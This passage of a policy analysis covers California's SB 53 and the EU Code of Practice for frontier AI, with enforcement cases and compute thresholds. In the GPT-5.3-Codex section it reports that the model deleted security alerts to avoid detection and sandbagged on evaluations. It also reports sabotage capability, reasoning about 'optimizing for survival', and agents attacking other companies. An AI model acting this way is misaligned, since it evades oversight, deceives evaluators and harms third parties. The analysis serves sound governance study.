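Of these four retreats, including Anthropic's, two came before SB 53 and two came after, so the law apparently neither started the trend nor stopped it. Not every revision fits the trend. When Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, though its changelog clearly identified eight of the improvements and none of the weakenings.

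SB 53 does address unannounced changes to a safety framework. By late March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. A large developer that made such a change today to the framework SB 53 requires would have to publish a justification.

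xAI may already have broken that rule. Zhu found no published account of any of its revisions, including the one of June 30, 2026, in which 24 existing commitments became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Zhu's study appeared in September, well after the 30 days had passed. Unless xAI published its reasons somewhere that Zhu didn't find, a laggard ignored the one duty in SB 53 that bears directly on backsliding, while the leader that made the most controversial change explained itself at length without having to.

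### Whether the argument supports a stronger common standard

If Anthropic can't adopt strong safeguards alone without rivals overtaking it, a law requiring the same safeguards of every company would remove the problem. But SB 53 lets each company choose its own safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's own logic implies it should push harder for regulation, and in March 2026 they thought its efforts fell short.

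Anthropic has since gone further, proposing in June that frontier developers be required to test their models and publish summaries of the results (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In the proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that a federal law should override state law only on the specific functions it takes over, and that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from other claims. These limits suggest that Anthropic was not only trying to escape state rules.

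A common standard would not address all of Anthropic's reasons. A regulator would face the same ambiguous tests, and a statute can't make an impossible level of security possible. These difficulties count against writing fixed thresholds into law. They fit better with Anthropic's recommendation in version 3.0 that independent bodies judge whether each developer has adequately argued that its systems are safe.

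Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if *all* competitors with highly capable models have strong ones. A Californian or federal law that left out even one capable foreign developer might therefore not trigger this promise.

The clauses about rivals also connect the two main hopes for these laws, that they will improve laggards and keep leaders from weakening their safeguards. One careless release by another company could be enough to justify weaker safeguards under OpenAI's clause, while Anthropic's cancels its promise to match its competitors if even one of them is careless. A law that made the least careful developer adopt real safeguards would therefore also help keep the leaders' promises in force. A law that only makes that developer publish a framework gives the leaders better evidence of how far behind it is, which they can use to justify relaxing their own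 safeguards.

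## The complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, so nobody could accuse it of breaking that promise. OpenAI did face such an accusation after it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog group, said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own safety framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

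### A precautionary rating

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched under that rating. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

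GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests. It improved most on Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The model passed 80% of the scenarios, up from its predecessor's 53%, although one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

OpenAI responded mainly with safeguards against people who want to use the model to attack others. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of hacking, tracked suspicious accounts, and asked people who frequently used the riskier abilities to verify their identity.

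The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Nolan says these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities.

### What "in conjunction with" would change

The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so on this reading the model needed those safeguards before release. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had applied them.

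OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long stretches. The company had stated this condition in the system card with the words "in conjunction with", and said that this clarified "ambiguous" wording in the framework. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't required. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it was complying with SB 53.

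OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy. A model that hacks well but can't work alone for long is dangerous mostly when a person directs it, and misuse safeguards address that risk. A misaligned model becomes much more dangerous when it can also plan and carry out a long operation by itself.

But SB 53 requires a developer to follow the policy it published, which may differ from the policy it meant to write. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the relevant documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. By calling its wording ambiguous, OpenAI claimed only that its reading was possible.

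### How autonomous the model was

OpenAI's defence also depends on whether it correctly judged the model's long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews such decisions.

The system card gives mixed evidence of long-horizon autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios with realistic constraints that Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for at least a day. But OpenAI wrote in the card that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model kept control of a target through unreliable connections, which took sustained planning and a lot of trial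 and error. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's definition of High makes its position harder to defend. The company could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex can automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which seems to require considerable autonomy. OpenAI could answer that attacking a small simulated network requires far less autonomy than running a campaign for weeks. That may be true, depending on how much autonomy counts as "long-range".

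The company also used two standards of proof. It assumed that the model might be dangerous at hacking because it lacked definitive evidence to rule that out, but it concluded that the model had too little autonomy to matter even though it had no definitive test for autonomy. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

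Other results suggest why those safeguards might have been useful. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off enough alerts to fail. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that recorded the alerts, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this weakness, the model kept trying similar methods. The exercise called for evading detection, so this isn't evidence of a hidden goal, but a model with one could use the same skill.

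Apollo Research gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage other AI models, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found that it rarely deceived anyone covertly, though it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions on subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo had explicitly told the model to commit the sabotage, and the tasks were short, so these results are weak evidence about long-range autonomy, but they do show that the risk covered by the disputed safeguards was more than theoretical.

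### A clarification or an amendment

If the framework had always contained the autonomy condition, OpenAI's sentence in the system card only explained it. Otherwise, OpenAI used the system card, rather than the framework itself, to narrow a safety commitment. If that was a material change, OpenAI had until March 7, 30 days after the card appeared, to publish the amended framework and its reasons for the change.

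Neither Nolan's article nor the coverage of California's later lawsuit against OpenAI mentions a change to the framework's wording. If OpenAI adds the condition, its rule will be clearer for future models. The edit won't settle what the old text required in February, because a company might add the same words to correct a mistake or to end an argument.

The clarification suggests that someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release. The law would then have allowed OpenAI either to apply the safeguards or to amend the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

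### The enforcement record

In February a representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex, or a lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 against any developer. The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, and that accusation also seems to have had no public outcome.

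The table sets the main public complaints and official actions side by side.

| 2026 | Action | Legal basis | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | OpenAI denies a violation; no public finding |
| August | A state official assesses the attack on Hugging Face | SB 53's duty to report incidents | The official says the attack fell below the reporting threshold |
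| September | The attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Investigation of incidents involving its models | A lawsuit in November |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition law | No ruling |
| November 16 | The attorney general sues OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | No ruling |

The state's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't clear OpenAI. The attorney general may have found the complaint weak, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case. His office sometimes announces investigations it considers important, as it did with the Hugging Face attack, so its silence makes it a little more likely that the February complaint was a low priority. But a public attack on another company is much harder to keep quiet about than a dispute over a sentence.

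The state's silence leaves other developers' lawyers to guess what the law means. Developers would have learned from a published decision in OpenAI's favour that the state accepts a reasonable reading of an ambiguous promise, or from a penalty that they need to fix their wording before a release.

### Why the state used older laws

The California Attorney General brought the November suit under two older statutes rather than SB 53. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported that the state wants civil penalties and a court order forcing OpenAI to change its business practices. SB 53's section on penalties provides only for civil penalties. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to prove what a particular sentence in OpenAI's framework meant before arguing that the company endangered and misled the public.

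SB 53 could still matter in the case. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could try to cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. The court may also have to decide what OpenAI's internal policies required, because the state accuses the company of breaking them. A ruling on this could influence how courts read safety frameworks, even if SB 53 plays little part in it.

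The nonprofits' suit also relies on the unfair competition law, which matters here because that law lets some private parties ask for a court order, while only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) opens by arguing that the companies can't control their systems and must be stopped. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes the suit's aim as a freeze on frontier development, a much larger demand than compliance with a safety framework. A narrower suit might ask a court to make one developer keep one published promise, though it is unclear whether courts would let private parties enforce SB 53 this way.

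So far the attorney general has focused mainly on the leading developers. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported at the end of September that the attorney general's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's late model card for Grok 4.5 and its apparently unexplained framework revision seem to have drawn no comparable public action. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Barmann, objected that the state's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

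The state has an obvious reason to start with OpenAI, whose agents attacked another company. But if it continues to pursue mostly the developers that publish and disclose the most, SB 53 will do little to constrain laggards, whatever its text requires of them.

### Precise promises and cautious ratings

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published its rule for High models, its rating for this model and a description of the safeguards it had applied, which an outsider could compare. Nobody could bring the same complaint against xAI under its June framework, because xAI doesn't publish the thresholds at which its safeguards change. OpenAI faces the same problem as Alder in the earlier example, except that Alder's breach was clear and OpenAI's is disputed.

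OpenAI's caution left it more exposed to the complaint. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule out the danger. If it had waited for definitive evidence before giving that rating, the Midas Project could not have complained of missing safeguards. A law that enforces the consequences of a rating but leaves the rating to the developer gives the developer a reason to rate its models lower. Williams and Freund described a similar incentive under Anthropic's old policy, and SB 53 adds a legal risk to that incentive.

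That risk need not make frameworks vague. OpenAI got into trouble partly because its wording was unclear, and an explicit autonomy condition would have protected it better than a general phrase about appropriate safeguards. Lawyers will probably write narrower promises and spell out every exception. Such a framework would be easier for outsiders to check but would commit the developer to less.

### Who decides what a promise means

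OpenAI was the first to interpret its framework, while deciding whether to release GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to consult the state or get approval for its interpretation in advance. The attorney general can challenge the interpretation afterwards, and a court can overrule it, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

The act also doesn't specify how to resolve ambiguities in a safety framework. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. That rule would favour the Midas Project's reading here and give developers a strong reason to write clearly. A court could instead ask what an informed reader would have understood, which would make the views of people like Calvin relevant. If a court accepted any reading the developer held in good faith, companies would gain from being unclear about the promises that are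 most expensive to keep.

The choice affects more than this sentence. For example, OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system depends on OpenAI's judgement of the rival's model and its protections. A developer that makes the final judgement on such conditions can comply fully with its framework and still decide, case by case, how much the framework requires.

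The February dispute concerned a kind of failure that OpenAI experienced on a large scale five months later, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran on different, experimental models, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards. OpenAI also isn't the only developer with weak safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups had told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A ruling that OpenAI had to apply its misalignment safeguards in February would not have settled whether those safeguards worked.

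## The EU Code of Practice

Under SB 53, OpenAI chose its own safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and was the first to interpret its own rule about when they applied. The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers less freedom on both points. It sets out what their risk management should contain, and signatories must give a regulator documents that the public may never see. The Code is therefore a better test than SB 53 of whether detailed rules can change a laggard's practices.

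### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

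The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Act describes them only in general terms.

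The Code, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. However, the Code's own text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

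A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must demonstrate compliance through other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What the safety chapter requires

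A signatory must have a safety framework and, within five business days of approving it, send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. At least once a year, the signatory must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any cases in which it didn't follow the framework.

The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also search for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, it must work out how the harm could occur and estimate how likely and how severe it would be.

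The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced them.

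The rules on testing are the most specific. Testers must try to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against models that underperform on purpose. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the developer looked for evaluators early and found none.

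Birch, the imaginary developer with the vague framework, would have a much harder time under these rules. It would have to explain why it tested its model for only five days, and it probably could not justify skipping the outside test. Alder could not avoid the rules by copying Birch's wording either, because a signatory's framework must remain "state-of-the-art" whenever it changes.

Under the Code, a developer's security must at least withstand a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Developers must also protect against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. The Code lists measures such as encrypting model weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access and isolating models in sandboxes, though developers may substitute others that achieve the same purpose. It doesn't expressly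 require protection against states, which Anthropic changed from a commitment to a recommendation in February 2026.

A developer must send the AI Office a report on a model by the time it releases the model. The report contains the developer's detailed justification for accepting the risks, all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let a reader check whether a low score reflects the model's lack of ability or a badly run test. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the developer first sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

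Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, even if no one was killed or injured. A California official decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but it fits the Code's category of serious breaches much more easily.

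### Which measures came from the leaders

Much of the chapter follows what leading developers had already written. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with those developers' commitments and practices. The table is a simpler comparison that uses the final text and adds SB 53.

| | Leaders before July 2025 | The Code | SB 53 |
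|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Anthropic had them from 2023, and others followed | Measurable tiers for each of four named risks | Thresholds of the developer's choice |
| Holding a model back | Anthropic promised to do so if safeguards fell short, with an exception for careless rivals | Required if the risks aren't acceptable | Not required |
| Outside testing | Some leaders used it when they chose to | Required, with two exceptions | A description of how the developer uses it |
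| Security of model weights | Anthropic had its ASL-3 controls | A minimum attacker and a list of measures | A description of the developer's approach |
| Report on each model | Public system cards | A full report to the regulator, with samples from tests | A public summary |
| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic's policy had no threshold for it, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025 | One of the four named risks | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
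| Independent research after release | At the developer's discretion | Free access for enough outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |

The requirements in the first five rows are codification in the usual sense, though the Code sets a higher minimum for most of them. Those in the last two rows go beyond what the leaders had promised. The Code even limits how long a developer may delay the release of an outside evaluator's findings, normally to 30 business days.

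Anthropic's treatment of manipulation risk is some evidence that the Code constrained a leader. In March 2026, Anthropic added its first risk tiers for manipulation to its legal compliance framework but left the risk out of its voluntary policy. The Code, which Anthropic had signed, very probably explains the difference, since SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation.

The Code may also have preserved part of the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped. As a signatory, Anthropic still commits not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, and the Code contains no exception for cases where rivals are careless. But Anthropic sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It could argue that another capable model adds little danger when competitors already sell similar ones, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

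### A standard that moves

A rule this detailed risks locking in current methods. The drafters tried to avoid this by tying many measures to the "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice. When someone invents a better test for deception, signatories should eventually have to use it, without any amendment to the Code. They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

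Taken literally, this is very demanding for laggards. In SaferAI's assessment, a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored almost three times as high as the median framework. SB 53 only encourages companies to close that gap.

The state of the art is difficult to determine. The developer judges it first, and a company with few safety staff may not know what its rivals' best teams are doing. Best practice also depends partly on what the industry accepts, so if all the leaders dropped a costly test together, a regulator would find it harder to insist on that test. Unlike SB 53, however, the Code has a rule for resolving unclear wording. Readers must interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under the Code, OpenAI would also have had to defend its "in conjunction with" reading on that basis.

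### What only the regulator sees

The Code depends mainly on the AI Office, whereas SB 53 depends on outsiders reading what companies publish. Signatories to the Code have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that are commercially sensitive or that would weaken their safeguards if published.

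xAI's June 2026 framework refers to risk tiers that xAI hasn't published, so the public can't tell whether those tiers are strict, lax or missing. But the AI Office should have the full text, and could object if the tiers aren't measurable. xAI also published its model card for Grok 4.5 late, but that doesn't show it broke the Code, because the AI Office may have received xAI's report on time.

Confidential reports can be franker than public ones, especially about ways around a model's safeguards, but they prevent outside scrutiny, the check that has worked best so far. Watchdog groups and reporters used published documents to find nearly all the known broken promises at xAI and OpenAI. If the AI Office misses a weak report, probably no one else will catch it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*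 (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the Code as a whole, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In the statement quoted in The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far.

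Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does add detail to the Act, whose Article 55 doesn't mention 20-day evaluations or free access for researchers. But Meta still has the Act's general duties, and without signing it has no agreed way to show that it meets them. In its 2026 framework, Meta promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, which the Code requires in model reports and SB 53 doesn't require. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such documents, so Meta may have been copying its rivals rather than following the Code.

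xAI's record suggests that signing did little by itself. The company announced its signature on July 31, 2025, and published its first finished framework three weeks later. Neither that framework nor the December version covered manipulation. xAI adopted the Code's structure on June 30, 2026, about a month before the Commission could start to impose fines. The Commission had acknowledged that signatories might need time, so the delay wasn't necessarily a breach. But the timing fits a company that responds to a deadline for enforcement more than to a promise.

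### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, while California can seek $1 million per violation.

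The Commission can also keep a model off the market. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a developer about to launch a flagship model, that threat is probably more serious than a fine.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that delayed other parts of the AI Act, did not change this date. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules cover particular uses of AI, such as in products that already need safety approval, rather than the developers of general-purpose models.

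The AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

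That approach could reach laggards better than California's has. California has acted publicly mainly after a scandal or a complaint, and outsiders have few grounds to complain about a developer that discloses little. The AI Office can question every covered developer and compare the answers. The Commission hasn't published those answers, so it is unclear whether the requests have made any developer more careful.

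The publicly known cases again concern two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Constantin wrote that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by December 6 the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine against any developer under these rules.

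The cases may depend on whether the Act applies to internal tests. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, which supports the broader view of the Act. But the Code is only a means of complying with the Act and can't extend it. If the lawyers are right, a company could break its commitments under the Code without breaking the law.

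The Hugging Face attack also raises doubts about incident reporting. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quoted Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If so, the five-day rule hadn't given the regulator an early warning, even from a company that had signed the Code. However, the company might have filed a confidential report that Benifei didn't know about.

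### Mistral

Mistral AI, a French company, should be the easiest developer to reach under European law. Yet it came last in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, with an overall grade of F.

Mistral signed the Code, but companies without systemic-risk models can sign too, and several small ones did. Whether Mistral has the systemic-risk duties depends on how much computing power it used for training, which can be estimated only roughly. By the approximation used earlier for Llama 4, Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from July 2024, would have passed 10^25 operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral plausibly used that many, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion at around the same time. But the Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

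Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has no such grace period. It is larger overall but uses only about 41 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to pass the threshold, nearly twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick used. Mistral may therefore have released its main model of 2025 without triggering the strictest duties. A bigger successor could pass the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as subject to those duties.

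Mistral has published little about how it manages severe risks. It promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but SaferAI still found none in December 2025. Mistral does publish the weights of many of its models, which lets outsiders test them directly but also remove their safeguards.

The low grade doesn't show that Mistral broke the Code. The index's evidence predates enforcement by two months, and reviewers couldn't see anything Mistral had sent to the AI Office in confidence.

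Even if Mistral has a model above the threshold, the Code would require less of it in some respects. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than an openly available model, and Chinese developers have released very capable open models. Mistral can also skip outside testing and the public summary if a new model is no riskier than one of its older models that counts as safe. That second exception wouldn't cover a clearly more capable flagship, for which Mistral would need a full framework and a report for the AI Office, though the public might see only a summary.

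## Chinese developers and firms below the thresholds

Mistral may have avoided the EU's strictest duties because it trained its main 2025 model with too little computing power to trigger them. SB 53's compute threshold is ten times higher, and its full duties also depend on revenue, so it covers fewer developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) puts both Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below SB 53's compute threshold. Four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, matter more because their models are closer to the frontier. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and did not grade Moonshot.

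### Four Chinese developers

The table shows how many training tokens a recent model from each company would need to reach SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It uses the same approximation as the earlier Llama 4 estimate (six operations per active parameter per training token) and gives a rough idea of how close each company is to the threshold. The parameter counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

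| Developer | Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 49 billion | About 340 trillion | Possibly, through an affiliate |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Unknown; 2.4 trillion in total | Unknown | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 104 billion | About 160 trillion | Unclear |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 40 billion | About 420 trillion | Doubtful |

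Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. That is about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. A newer model, GLM-5.4, runs some of its layers several times for each token (Willison, 2026), so the usual formula would understate its compute. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credited it with some useful preparation for incidents and for risks from internal use.

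V4 Pro is very unlikely to count as a frontier model in California, because DeepSeek would have had to train it on about twelve times as many tokens as Z.ai used for GLM-5. DeepSeek's revenue is harder to judge. Its founder also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose revenue would be counted with DeepSeek's because the two firms are affiliates.

Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so a single large training run could subject it to every duty in the act. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that the team behind its Qwen models shares responsibility for safety with a company-wide security team.

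Of the three companies with a known parameter count, Moonshot is the closest to California's threshold. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reported that Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training tokens, chips or computing hours. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company's previous model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot doubled that for K3, the original training run took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had "substantially larger post-training compute", which SB 53 also counts. But on the same assumption, the extra training would have to use four times as much compute as the original run to cross the threshold.

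K3 probably crosses the EU's lower threshold, which it would reach after training on about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot offers the model in Europe, it may have duties there that it doesn't have in California.

These companies have had to use compute more efficiently because they have less of it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot's K3 model gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2 did.

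American officials and companies offer another explanation, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with American models this way. If so, developers can stay under a compute threshold more easily than it seems, because the operations used to train the stronger model don't count towards the weaker one's total.

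### Whether California could enforce the act

SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based. If Alibaba trained a large enough model, it would be a large frontier developer on the same terms as Google. A California court would still need a connection between the company and the state, such as sales to customers there, and the attorney general would need a way to collect the penalty. Both requirements would be easiest to meet with Alibaba, which sells cloud services in the United States. The other three have less to lose there, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a California fine.

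California has more influence over Chinese developers' customers than over the developers themselves. Fortune reported that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Both companies are based in San Francisco and could ask Moonshot for a safety framework before using its models, but SB 53 doesn't require them to. A customer can download a model and run it without buying anything from its developer, which would weaken the connection to California that a court needs for jurisdiction over the developer.

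The compute threshold may not exclude every Chinese company for long. Forkast cited an August Financial Times report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was training a model with 10 trillion parameters. ByteDance had not confirmed the report. A model that large could exceed the compute threshold, and ByteDance's revenue is far above the revenue threshold.

### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

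An American lab can raise billions of dollars and train a model above the compute threshold while it has almost no revenue. SB 53 would hold it only to the smaller developers' duties, and it would face no fine for ignoring them.

The gap is widest for a laboratory that does not release its models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Such a company has no releases to cover in transparency reports. Even if it crossed the compute threshold, it would not have to provide a safety framework or summaries of risk from internal use.

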